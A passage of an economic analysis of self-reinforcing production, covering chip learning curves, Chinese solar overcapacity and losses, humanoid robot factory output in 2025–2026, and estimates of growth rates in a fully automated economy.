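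Experience matters in chipmaking because so many chips fail. Early in production as much as 90% of a new chip's output can be faulty, and with practice this can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience. They also estimated how much a firm learned from chips that other firms made. On average, a rival's chip taught it about three-tenths as much as one of its own, which gives

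experience = own output + 0.3 × everyone else's output.

Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips, of which the leader made 30 million and a newer firm 5 million. If firms learned only from their own production, the leader would have six times as much experience, and its costs would be 44% lower than the newer firm's. With the formula above, the leader's experience is 51 million chips and the newer firm's is 33.5 million, so the leader's costs are only 13% lower.

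Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. This mattered at the time because many Americans feared that Japanese chipmakers were keeping their knowledge at home. The data could not show how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed jobs or talked to each other, or firms may have traded information in joint ventures.

Little of the experience carried over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial benefit in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64K chips, seven firms entered without experience making memory chips, while five others left. Each generation lasted three to five years, so even the firm that learned fastest soon had to start again.

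Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they estimated costs from prices and market shares, using assumptions about how firms compete and how buyers respond to prices. Under other plausible assumptions about buyers, a firm learns between 0.2 and 0.4 times as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own. The finding about generations may not apply to other products. In *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, Gruber (1998) studied EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. Gruber also found that firms learn mostly from their own production, but that experience often carried over to later generations. When experience carries over, a leading firm has a better chance of keeping its lead.

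### Solar factories for sale

Chinese solar manufacturing combines quick learning, rapid expansion and easy access to machines on a far larger scale. A silicon panel starts as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Factories turn it into thin wafers, make the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and join the cells into panels, also called modules. In 2024 China made 93% of the world's polysilicon, 97% of its wafers, 92% of its cells and 86% of its modules, according to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS.

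Solar panels are capital goods, because they produce electricity, but a panel factory cannot build another panel factory. The nearest thing to a production loop involves equipment makers. As panel makers expanded, they ordered more machines, which gave Chinese equipment makers the money and experience to build better ones.

Chinese solar companies were buying some domestic equipment by about 2008, according to SEMI, a trade association for equipment makers. A decade later, Chinese suppliers were winning large contracts for new polysilicon plants. Bernreuter Research's *Chinese equipment makers capture domestic polysilicon market* reported that GT Advanced Technologies, an American company that had once supplied such plants, seemed to have lost out.

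Some equipment makers now sell complete production lines. China S.C, one of the largest, offers ready-made lines for four types of solar cell, according to TaiyangNews' *China S.C Showcases Its Turnkey Cell Manufacturing Solutions*. Maxwell, another Chinese firm, offers them for one advanced type, according to TaiyangNews' *HJT Solar Cells Equipment Suppliers' Overview*. A company that buys a complete line gets much of the supplier's knowledge with the equipment, so it doesn't have to choose dozens of machines and work out how to make them run together.

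Ready-made production lines help explain why the industry changes technology so quickly. An improved cell called TOPCon went from 8% of the market to 70% in three years. By 2024 the average mass-produced TOPCon cell turned 25.4% of sunlight into electricity, compared with 21.8% for the leading type in 2018, so a panel of the same size could produce about a sixth more power. But a better cell gave its first makers only a short lead, because their rivals could buy lines for it too. American toolmakers in the nineteenth century also sold machines to their customers' competitors.

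### Twice as many factories as the world needed

In 2020 China promised to cut its carbon emissions, and local governments responded by offering solar companies land, tax breaks and finance. So many companies expanded that by 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many panels as were being installed. CSIS reports that panel prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25% in 2024, a total drop of more than 60%. The price of polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan a tonne to 65,000 in 2023, and then by another 40%.

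The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Recent trends*. China's top five cut their workforces by more than 30% that year, and over 40 smaller firms went bankrupt, sold themselves or left the industry.

The losses continued. 陆 (2026), in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*, a Chinese news report, gives the results of six leading manufacturers (some figures for April–June follow from the percentage changes it reports):

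| Loss in billion yuan | January–September 2026 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongwei | 6.76 | 2.68 | 1.64 |
| LONGi | 4.71 | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| TCL Zhonghuan | 4.56 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| JA Solar | 3.64 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| Jinko | 3.37 | 1.73 | 0.29 |
| Trina | 1.94 | Profit of 0.01 | 1.67 |

The six companies lost almost 25 billion yuan (about $3.7 billion) in nine months. LONGi had lost money for twelve quarters in a row by September 2026, according to *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026). Its loss for the nine months was about 11% of its sales.

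Other parts of the solar business were still profitable. Across 99 listed solar companies, 魏 counted 37.1 billion yuan of losses and 36.1 billion yuan of profits. The most profitable company was Sungrow, which makes inverters, the devices that convert a panel's current into the kind the grid uses. Equipment makers suffered later than panel makers, once their customers stopped building factories. One of them, Maxwell, earned 34 million yuan in July–September, down from 134 million in the previous three months. Investment in new clean technology factories in China fell 70% between 2023 and 2025, mostly because of solar, according to Clean Investment Monitor.

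Lower demand made matters worse in 2026. China installed 111 gigawatts of panels in the first nine months, compared with 240 in the same period of 2025. The 2025 figure was unusually high because developers had rushed to finish projects before electricity pricing changed that June. In July–September 2026, installations were 38% higher than a year earlier.

### Why factories that lose money keep running

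A factory can lose money and still be worth running, because most of the money spent on building it is gone whether it runs or not. Suppose a solar panel costs 0.70 yuan per watt in materials, electricity and wages, plus 0.15 yuan to recover the cost of the factory. If the price is 0.75 yuan, the owner loses 0.10 yuan on each watt. If the factory closed, the owner would lose 0.15 yuan for each watt it could have made. The owner and its competitors therefore keep producing until the price approaches 0.70 yuan.

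Chinese solar companies' accounts fit this explanation. TCL Zhonghuan told investors in 2026 that prices were staying close to cash costs, which include the costs of running a factory but not of building it. JA Solar reported a loss of 0.97 billion yuan in July–September, yet its operations brought in 3.12 billion yuan more cash than they used. Some of that cash may have come from selling inventory or paying suppliers later, but a company whose operations bring in cash can survive for a long time while reporting losses.

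The same calculation explains why companies expanded so much. When prices were high, each company could expect a profit from a new factory and could buy the machines. None had to bear the losses that its factory would cause the others. A faster production loop would make this problem worse, because companies could add more capacity before they saw prices fall.

The Chinese government has tried to reduce capacity. In 2025 it backed a plan for large polysilicon makers to buy and close about a third of the industry's capacity, and inspectors checked the energy use of 41 companies. The platform for buying the factories started in December with 3 billion yuan, less than half of what Tongwei alone lost in the first nine months of 2026. In April 2026 the government also ended a tax rebate on solar exports (Slav, 2026, *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount*). Ending the rebate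 may discourage excess production in the long run, but it hurt exporters immediately.

By September 2026 regulators had added limits on energy use and a common method of calculating costs, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). Officials need to agree on what a company's costs are before they can punish it for selling below cost. The energy limits take effect in January 2027 and should force the least efficient plants to close.

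Five of the six companies in the table lost less in July–September than in the previous quarter. But polysilicon plants were running at only about 35% of capacity in October. At the end of that month, the industry held 587,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, enough to supply Chinese wafer makers for six and a half months at November's rate.

### Dominance as the prize

CSIS argues that the price war is strengthening China's position. Panels made in Europe, India and the United States often cost 50–100% more than imports, so manufacturers there struggle even with subsidies. The Swiss company Meyer Burger closed its main German factory in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Chinese companies also hold efficiency records for experimental cells, which may help them lead the next generation. On this view, controlling an industry that every country needs is worth a few years of losses.

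For the Chinese state, that may be right. It has a secure supply of cheap panels, and clean technology exports, including batteries and electric cars, brought in more than $165 billion in 2025. Control of the machines also gives it some power over foreign competitors. Tesla wants to build factories in the United States that can make 100 gigawatts of solar equipment a year by the end of 2028. It has sought about $2.9 billion of production equipment from Chinese suppliers, and some of that equipment needs a Chinese export permit, according to GMT8 Press.

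The argument is much weaker for the companies and their shareholders. Suntech and LDK were among the largest Chinese solar manufacturers before an earlier glut, and both collapsed in 2013. China increased its lead without them. The survivors were larger and more competitive, but a decade later they were losing money too. If today's survivors raise prices, the same equipment makers will be eager to sell production lines to new competitors. BYD faced a similar problem in cars, where its efficient factories did not protect it from Chinese rivals with similar strengths.

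Much of the benefit went to panel buyers, including those abroad. When a Chinese company sells a panel abroad for less than it cost to make, its shareholders and lenders in effect subsidize the buyer's electricity.

China's dominance also varies along the supply chain. According to an IEA study reported by pv magazine Australia (2026), factories outside China could in theory have assembled enough solar panels in 2024 to meet most of the demand outside China. Protected by high tariffs, American panel-assembly capacity grew from 14.5 gigawatts in 2023 to more than 50 in early 2025, but the factories still import most of their wafers and cells. The IEA expects China's share of the world's panel supply to fall from 80% in 2024 to a little over 70% in 2030, while India's rises from 4% to 10%. It expects China to keep more than 80% of the supply of wafers and polysilicon.

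## Humanoid robot factories in 2025 and 2026

Chinese companies are expanding humanoid robot production much as they expanded solar manufacturing, with government support and more capacity than customers currently need. Unlike solar panels, humanoid robots could in principle do any job that a person does in the factories that make them, because they have arms, hands and either legs or a wheeled base. If they did those jobs well, the factories would form a production loop.

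UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, says it has reached this stage. On 12 September 2026 it began production at a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, under the slogan "robots making robots". According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant covers 14,000 square metres, can make 10,000 humanoids a year and finishes one every ten minutes. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) repeats the last two figures, which are UBTECH's claims about the plant's capacity rather than records of its output.

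### What the robots do in Liuzhou

UBTECH's wheeled Cruzr robots take parts off pallets, stack them, load them and carry them around the plant alongside human workers. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists other equipment for final assembly: robotic arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators, which take the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into place. People probably still do much of the assembly, since these manipulators need workers to operate them.

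The Chinese robot maker Leju Robotics and a machinery company run a plant in Foshan that can make 10,000 humanoids a year. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) describes technicians there working with automated equipment to assemble arms, legs, torsos and heads. At the end of the line, a technician gives each robot a firm push to test its balance.

The humanoids in Liuzhou mostly keep the production line supplied. Simpler machines, such as the driverless carts at General Motors' Hamtramck plant, have done some of this work for decades.

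At ten minutes per robot, the stated capacity of 10,000 robots a year requires about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift on 208 days. A line running nonstop would make about 52,600 robots a year, if the rest of the plant could keep up. UBTECH says it tests every robot for more than four hours, so at six robots an hour it must have at least 24 on test at any time. Its automated warehouse holds 112 finished robots, about 19 hours of production.

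The line could make 100 Cruzr robots in about 17 hours, but as at FANUC, robots are only a small part of what a new plant needs. A second plant would also need a building, robotic arms, test equipment and a supply of parts, so closure by value is probably very low.

Sales are still far below the plant's capacity. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports another 921 in the first half of 2026. Gasgoo reports 16,123 humanoids for the same six months, but nearly all were small robots for schools and homes. UBTECH's revenue averaged about 2,150 yuan per small robot and 641,000 yuan (roughly $95,000) per full-size one, including services.

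The company had earlier planned to reach a capacity of 5,000 industrial humanoids in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027, according to Shenzhen Government Online. It mentions an annual production target of 10,000 in its 2026 results. Running one shift each weekday, the Liuzhou plant could make at most about 3,800 robots between its opening and the end of the year.

Many of UBTECH's newest orders are for robots that will not work in factories. UBTECH (2026) reported more than 13,000 orders for the U1, a lifelike companion robot, by the end of June. ChinaTechNews' *UBTECH Seals Deal to Supply 400 Bionic Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that in November a chain of luxury car dealerships ordered 400 of them for its showrooms.

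### Planned and actual output elsewhere

Figure, a Californian company, preceded UBTECH in promising robots that build robots. In 2025 it announced a factory that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. In *BotQ*, Figure said that its humanoids would help build others that same year by assembling important components and carrying goods between workstations. In a later account of its progress, Figure lists internal research, data collection, housework and commercial trials as uses for its new robots, but not work on its own production line.

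Figure says it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and that over 80% of its robots pass their final tests the first time. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03, its current model, by early November 2026. But at one robot an hour, Figure could make at most 8,760 a year, which is short of 12,000.

Actual output seems to have been much lower. Koetsier estimated in *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month* that Figure shipped 60 robots in February 2026, 120 in March and perhaps 240 in April. If those estimates are right, Figure built fewer than 600 in the next six months, or under 100 a month. At its stated pace, building that many would take less than 100 hours a month.

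Figure also says that its current model costs 90% less than the previous one. A simpler design probably explains much of this saving. Parts that used to spend more than a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now come out of steel moulds in under 20 seconds. Tesla similarly gained more from large castings than from adding robots.

The two largest makers of humanoid robots by number are AgiBot, in Shanghai, and Unitree. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids and Unitree 5,900, out of a world total of 19,100, according to TechNode (2026). Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of that total. AGIBOT (2026) cites a higher estimate from the market research firm Counterpoint, of 9,700 AgiBot humanoids out of more than 22,000 worldwide.

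The American company Agility makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit at a plant in Oregon, with a target of 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the plant currently makes about 150 to 500 a year. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with Agility's revenue, although the company rents out some robots, which spreads the income over several years. Its revenue was $1.8 million in 2025, according to Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026), and $174,362 in the first half of 2026, with no robot sales, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but it comes from a related party and deliveries start in 2027.

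*China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters article by Chen, Baptista and Park (2026), draws on nearly 1,000 government purchases and 40 interviews. It reports that Lingyi iTech, a parts supplier, began assembling robots for other brands in Beijing in May 2026. The company's first target is 10,000 robots a year, and it aims for 500,000 by 2030. The article also reports that Tesla had not put its humanoid, Optimus, on public sale by August.

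| Maker | Stated yearly capacity or target | Latest output |
|---|---|---|
| UBTECH (Liuzhou) | 10,000 | 921 full-size robots sold in January–June 2026, before the plant opened |
| Leju (Foshan) | 10,000 | |
| Lingyi iTech (Beijing) | 10,000 | |
| Figure | 12,000 | 1,000 of its current model by early November 2026 |
| Agility | 10,000 | 150–500 a year (estimate) |
| AgiBot | | 8,400–9,700 shipped in January–June 2026 |
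| Unitree | | 5,900 shipped in January–June 2026 |
| Tesla | | Optimus not on public sale by August 2026 |

The five plants with a stated capacity could together make 52,000 robots a year. Forecasters expected 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids to ship worldwide in 2026, though an official at China's industry ministry expected Chinese companies alone to build over 100,000. AgiBot and Unitree, whose factories are not among the five, had shipped three-quarters of the robots in TechNode's count.

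### How well humanoids work, and who buys them

Humanoid robots are still slower than people. In January 2026, UBTECH's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said that its Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality (Ngo, 2026, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*). An employee at a government-funded training centre in Liuzhou told Reuters that the robots could do simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed but might catch up in two or three years.

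A slow robot can still be worth buying if it works long hours. An analyst quoted in The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) thought 80% of human efficiency might be enough, because robots take no breaks or holidays. At half a person's speed, a robot that runs for 20 hours a day does ten hours of human work, or 1.25 eight-hour shifts. If a Chinese factory worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, the robot saves 125,000 yuan a year. At UBTECH's average price, it would pay for itself in about five years, or about thirteen at a fifth of a person's speed. These estimates exclude repairs and supervision.

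Errors may be a bigger problem than speed, because a person has to correct them. UBTECH reports that its robots have a 75% success rate in its laboratory at picking up material, loading it, unloading it and putting it down in sequence. A robot that attempted this once a minute would fail 15 times an hour. Galbot, a Chinese company whose wheeled robots fetch medicines in pharmacies, claims a success rate above 95% at about one item a minute, which would mean no more than three failures an hour. Its robots work in a small space with fixed shelves, so the task is easier than most factory work.

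Only some trials have grown. The logistics company GXO started testing Agility's humanoid robot Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that Digit has since moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at GXO's warehouse in Georgia, which averages about 115 a day since the contract was signed. The robots may have reached the total sooner, but even at twice that rate, a person lifting one box a minute could match their daily output in under four hours. Nexithon Technologies counts three robots at Agility's main customer.

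Humanoid robots have been harder to use in car factories. Figure's chief executive described a "fleet" of robots at BMW in early 2025, but a BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one worked in its South Carolina plant at any time, and outside production hours. The Chinese car brand Zeekr tested UBTECH's robots for sorting and moving parts in 2025. Its parent company, Geely, told Reuters in 2026 that robotic arms and automated vehicles still handled all the key tasks on the line. Humanoids compete with these machines as well as with people, and conventional robots are usually faster and more reliable at a fixed task.

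Many humanoids do no factory work. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) describes most humanoids as performers rather than workers. The founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimated that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 installed in 2025 were working, and that customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. TechNode reported that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments in early 2026, but this may not contradict the estimate, since commercial uses can include entertainment, such as dancing at a shop opening.

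The Chinese state is a major customer. National and local governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. The contracts UBTECH won from state-owned companies in the last quarter of 2025 were worth slightly more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year. Private manufacturers may also be buying partly because they fear falling behind. Tam suggested that competitors such as BYD might have this worry if Tesla put its own humanoids to work. Manufacturers who believe that automation gives a lasting lead may therefore buy robots before the robots have proved useful.

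### What would limit production if demand took off

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months, compared with every eight years for robot arms. TechNode's newer figures fit this trend, rising from 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 in the first half of 2026, a doubling time of just over six months. Denain and Rivière do not expect the trend to be reliable, because it is much easier to go from hundreds of robots to thousands than from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or marketing.

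If humanoids became good enough for ordinary work, building new factories would be the first limit on production. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese company could build one in six to nine months if demand were strong, although ten to twelve is more usual. Most Western countries need two years or more, but an American company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Lingyi iTech says it went from planning to production in four months with the city's help.

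In a market that doubles every six months, sales would nearly triple during a nine-month construction project and grow sixteenfold during a two-year one. A Western company would have to risk building a factory for sixteen times its current sales to keep its market share.

The next limit would be *precision reducers*, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with more force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. To find the ceiling, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type by the number that one fairly simple humanoid needs (the number of strain-wave gears below follows from their ceiling):

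| Type of gear | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other joints under load) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (often elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The robot needs all three types of gear, so the type in shortest supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. The true limit is lower because other industries need these gears too. If they used three-quarters of the supply, enough would remain for 125,000 humanoids. More skilful hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could triple the number of gears per robot. If the need for every type tripled, the limit would fall from 500,000 to about 170,000, before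 accounting for other industries' demand.

Gear makers can expand, though. They work to tolerances of micrometres and do not need the clean rooms that chipmakers need. Denain and Rivière think that a jump in demand could raise output ten- to thirtyfold, compared with the fourfold growth by 2030 that current plans imply. But if humanoid production keeps doubling at its current rate, doubling the supply of gears postpones the limit by only six months. At that rate, production would grow from about 55,000 robots in 2026 to 500,000 a year in a little over a year and a half.

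Most other parts would run short much later. Manufacturers already make enough torque sensors and precise position sensors each year for 1.25 million humanoids, as well as seven billion cameras. If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible, allowing for limits on both factories and gears.

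### Where robots could first speed up robot making

Those projections assume that people build and run the factories. Denain and Rivière suggest that capable humanoids could later shorten the timeline by assembling robots, making components, helping to build factories and producing training data. They expect this to matter only after the first few waves of production, once many capable robots are at work.

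As with robot arms, automating assembly would probably save little money. Agility planned for 500 staff at a plant making 10,000 robots a year, or about 100 hours of work per robot. Denain and Rivière think 6,000 a year is more realistic, which would mean about 170 hours per robot. At $40 an hour, the labour costs $4,000 to $6,700 per robot. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for an earlier version of Optimus cost $50,000 to $60,000 at low volumes. If Agility's staffing is typical, robots that assembled other robots for free would cut the cost of each robot by only about a tenth. Making gears or building factories faster would raise output more, but those jobs are harder for today's humanoids.

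Having more robots already helps companies make better ones, because the robots supply training data. Figure and UBTECH both use data from their robots to improve the AI that controls them. Chen and colleagues cite industry estimates that humanoid makers have about 500,000 hours of high-quality data and need 100 million. If each robot recorded 2,000 hours a year, about 50,000 robots, roughly the world's output in 2026, could collect the rest in a year.

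At the moment, people would have to guide most of those robots, so this kind of loop needs a growing workforce, just as Shubov's space factory needed more human operators as it grew. At the Liuzhou training centre, trainers wear headsets and move the robots' arms with hand-held controllers. A novice gets one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer gets one in 50. Staff there told Reuters that the centre depends on subsidies and has no clear way to make a profit.

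Companies may not need a large fleet of robots to collect data. Figure also trains its AI on videos of people doing tasks. It says that 210,000 people upload videos each week and that it takes in 81 minutes of training data every second, which is about 43 million hours a year. Nobody knows how useful an hour of such video is compared with an hour of a robot doing the task. If it is very useful, a newcomer could catch up by paying people to film themselves, and having built the most robots would be less of an advantage.

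### Chinese suppliers and the advantage of location

So far, the evidence suggests that having suppliers nearby matters more than automating any one plant. Chinese makers have almost the whole market even though technicians still assemble many of their robots. Ni, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing, attributes their cost advantage to the electric car industry, which uses many of the same parts. Denain and Rivière add that gear makers, robot makers and customers in the same Chinese industrial areas can improve their products faster than Japanese suppliers farther from their customers. DJI had a similar advantage over GoPro in drones.

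Prices also suggest that humanoid robots cost less to build in China. Leju's full-size robot sold for about $46,000 in 2025, less than Morgan Stanley's estimate of the cost of an Optimus's parts alone. This comparison may exaggerate the difference in cost, because the two machines differ and fierce competition may be pushing Chinese prices too low for manufacturers to make a profit.

UBTECH's spending also suggests it considers suppliers more important than buildings. It set aside three-quarters of the HK$3.06 billion it raised in November 2025 for buying or investing in companies that could supply it or use its products, and less than 1% for construction and renovation. In 2026 it paid 1.67 billion yuan for control of a company that makes garden machinery and parts for cars and hydraulic systems. If that company starts making parts for humanoids, the purchase will increase the loop's closure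 more than a few extra Cruzr robots in Liuzhou could.

According to a Chinese academic quoted by People's Daily Online, components for humanoids have no common standards, and the supply of sensors is still underdeveloped. Each model therefore needs its own calibration. Figure found the supply chain so immature that it designed most of its own components and assembles its motors, hands and batteries itself.

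A good supplier network helps every company in the area, so it does not give any one of them a lasting lead. China has more than 150 humanoid companies, and a new brand can pay Lingyi iTech to assemble its robots instead of building a factory. Competition is already passing some of the gains to customers. The price of renting a dancing robot in China fell from about $1,500 a day in 2025 to between $440 and $600 in 2026. UBTECH lost 339 million yuan in the first half of 2026, although its revenue had doubled. Many founders and investors expect weaker companies to fail or merge from late 2026 onwards, but their suppliers could then sell parts to the survivors.

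Foreign makers could still depend on those suppliers. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, which protects Figure and Agility from Chinese competitors at home. The ban does not give them cheaper gears or motors, or shorten the two years a new American factory usually takes.

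## Calculations for a fully automated economy

The humanoid robot factories of 2026 still need people to assemble robots, run the lines and collect training data. Some researchers have calculated how fast production could grow under *full automation*, in which machines do all the physical and mental work of production, including building and repairing machines. The production loop would then cover the whole economy instead of one factory. Gears and chips could still run short, but only if one part of the loop grew more slowly than the rest.

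Forethought uses the term *industrial explosion* for the rapid acceleration of physical production once AI and robots replace human labour. Davidson and Hadshar present the figures in their 2025 Forethought note as rough. In 2026, Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving made a much more detailed calculation from government statistics.

### Forethought's three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them at each step, while other AI systems planned production for whole factories. Forethought estimates that workers would become about twice as productive, that better organisation would triple output, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together these multiply output by twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. In a later version of the note, it expects the tenfold gain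 within a few years.

The estimate is based on current productivity gaps. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The size of these gaps does not show how much of them AI could close, since a firm may also do well because of its location or brand. The estimate also leaves out equipment. Workers who assemble ten times as many robots need ten times as many parts, which requires building plants to make them.

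In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines take over because small things are quicker to build. As evidence for how fast this could become, Forethought cites fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. The third stage depends on technology that nobody has, so the second matters more for judging production loops.

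### How long the first doubling would take

Forethought estimates the first doubling time of a robot workforce in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note mistakenly says billions, and its summary table inverts both formulas.) Dividing the capital by the yearly value added gives 2.1 years for factories to add as much value as their capital is worth. If new factories also started producing immediately, the capital stock would double in about 1.4 years.

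Wages are very roughly half the cost of making new capital, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. It then allows for AI managing the factories two to four times as well, and estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

The other estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

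That is too fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. Suppose $30,000 of the $100,000 pays for factories and machines whose owners spread the cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubles in T years, the owners have to build new factories within T years, and the charge rises to $30,000 × 10 / T. The robot's earnings must then cover

240,000 × T = 70,000 + 300,000 / T,

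which gives a T of about 1.3 years. Forethought also allows for the high cost of building quickly and gets one to two years. It then cuts this to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of today's price. Its appendix ends less boldly, with a doubling time "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades".

Later doublings would be faster if robots became easier to make. In most industries that Forethought lists, production has to double between one and ten times before the cost halves. The figure is about three for the American economy as a whole, and Forethought guesses one to five for robots. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that the time for each later one falls in proportion to the cost.

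| Doublings of production that halve the cost | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 15 weeks |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |

Nobody can build a factory in 17 hours, so the last row mainly shows where a learning curve stops being a useful guide. Forethought adds that cheaper robots would not help much if buildings, power lines or some other kind of capital stayed expensive.

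### Binder's method in a two-industry economy

Forethought's first estimate treats manufacturing as a single factory that produces copies of itself. Real factories need power, and power stations need machines, so the growth rate depends on what all the industries need from each other. Binder calculates it from *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

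An economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. To make $1 of machines a year, the machine industry needs $1 of machines as capital and $0.20 of energy. To make $1 of energy a year, the energy industry needs $3 of machines. The energy behind each $1 of machines therefore ties up another 0.20 × $3 = $0.60 of capital. If all new machines go back into production and nothing wears out, the economy grows at

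1 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.625 a year,

and doubles in about 1.1 years.

The economy reaches this rate only with the right mix of industries. With $160 of machines, $100 should be in machine factories and $60 in power stations. If only $30 is in power stations, they supply $10 of energy, enough to make $50 of new machines. This shortage of electricity halves the economy's growth to 31% a year.

Including robots changes the result only slightly. If each $1 of machines also requires $0.10 of robots to do the work, the capital behind that $1 rises from $1.60 to $1.70, and growth falls to 0.59. The effect is small because robots are just another capital good in this calculation, and their value is small compared with that of the factories and power stations they work in.

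With hundreds of industries, the same calculation takes the form

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Table A gives the dollars of each good that an industry uses up to make a dollar of its own product, B gives the capital it must hold, and D gives the worn-out capital it must replace each year. The equation divides all output among materials, replacement and growth, leaving nothing for people to consume. In the example, A contains the 0.20 of energy, B contains the 1 and the 3, and D is zero.

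This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. A computer solves it by finding the growth rate g at which some fixed mix of industries, all with positive output, satisfies the equation. This g is the *maximum growth rate*, the fastest steady growth an economy can sustain if it reinvests all output. It is also called the von Neumann growth rate, because von Neumann worked out how to compute it.

### What the American figures give

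*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the equation to 398 American industries, using their production methods of 2017. It replaces human workers with $30,000 robots and with AI running in data centres, and then adds further costs one at a time:

| Growth per year, including | Plants run as today | Plants run day and night, with normal stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
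| Cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled capital for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Time to build and install | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Before accounting for consumption, it would grow at 0.59 to 0.95 a year and double in between nine months and 1.2 years. A less detailed calculation for 18 other rich countries gave similar results. For comparison, total American output grew by 52% over five years during the Second World War.

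In the top row, running every plant every hour of the week raises the growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38, which suggests that existing equipment could make little more than twice what it makes now. Most of a tenfold gain in Forethought's first stage would have to come from new machines or much better use of each hour.

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery would rise from 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% of output, and data centres 0.5%.

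In Binder's table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year when plants run day and night, and raises the doubling time from 0.88 years to 1.5. This seems inconsistent with his claim that, because these shares are so small, such an increase would not change the growth rate significantly. The higher cost may be the better guide to early robots. UBTECH's full-size humanoids sell for about $95,000 and work at most half as fast as a person, so matching one robot that worked at human speed would cost at least $190,000, six times what Binder assumes.

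The construction lag appears in his model much as it does in the simple growth formula for a single firm. The bottom two rows of the table assume an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The six-month wait corresponds to a construction time of about a year, which is at the short end of what factories take now.

### Oil, metals and consumption

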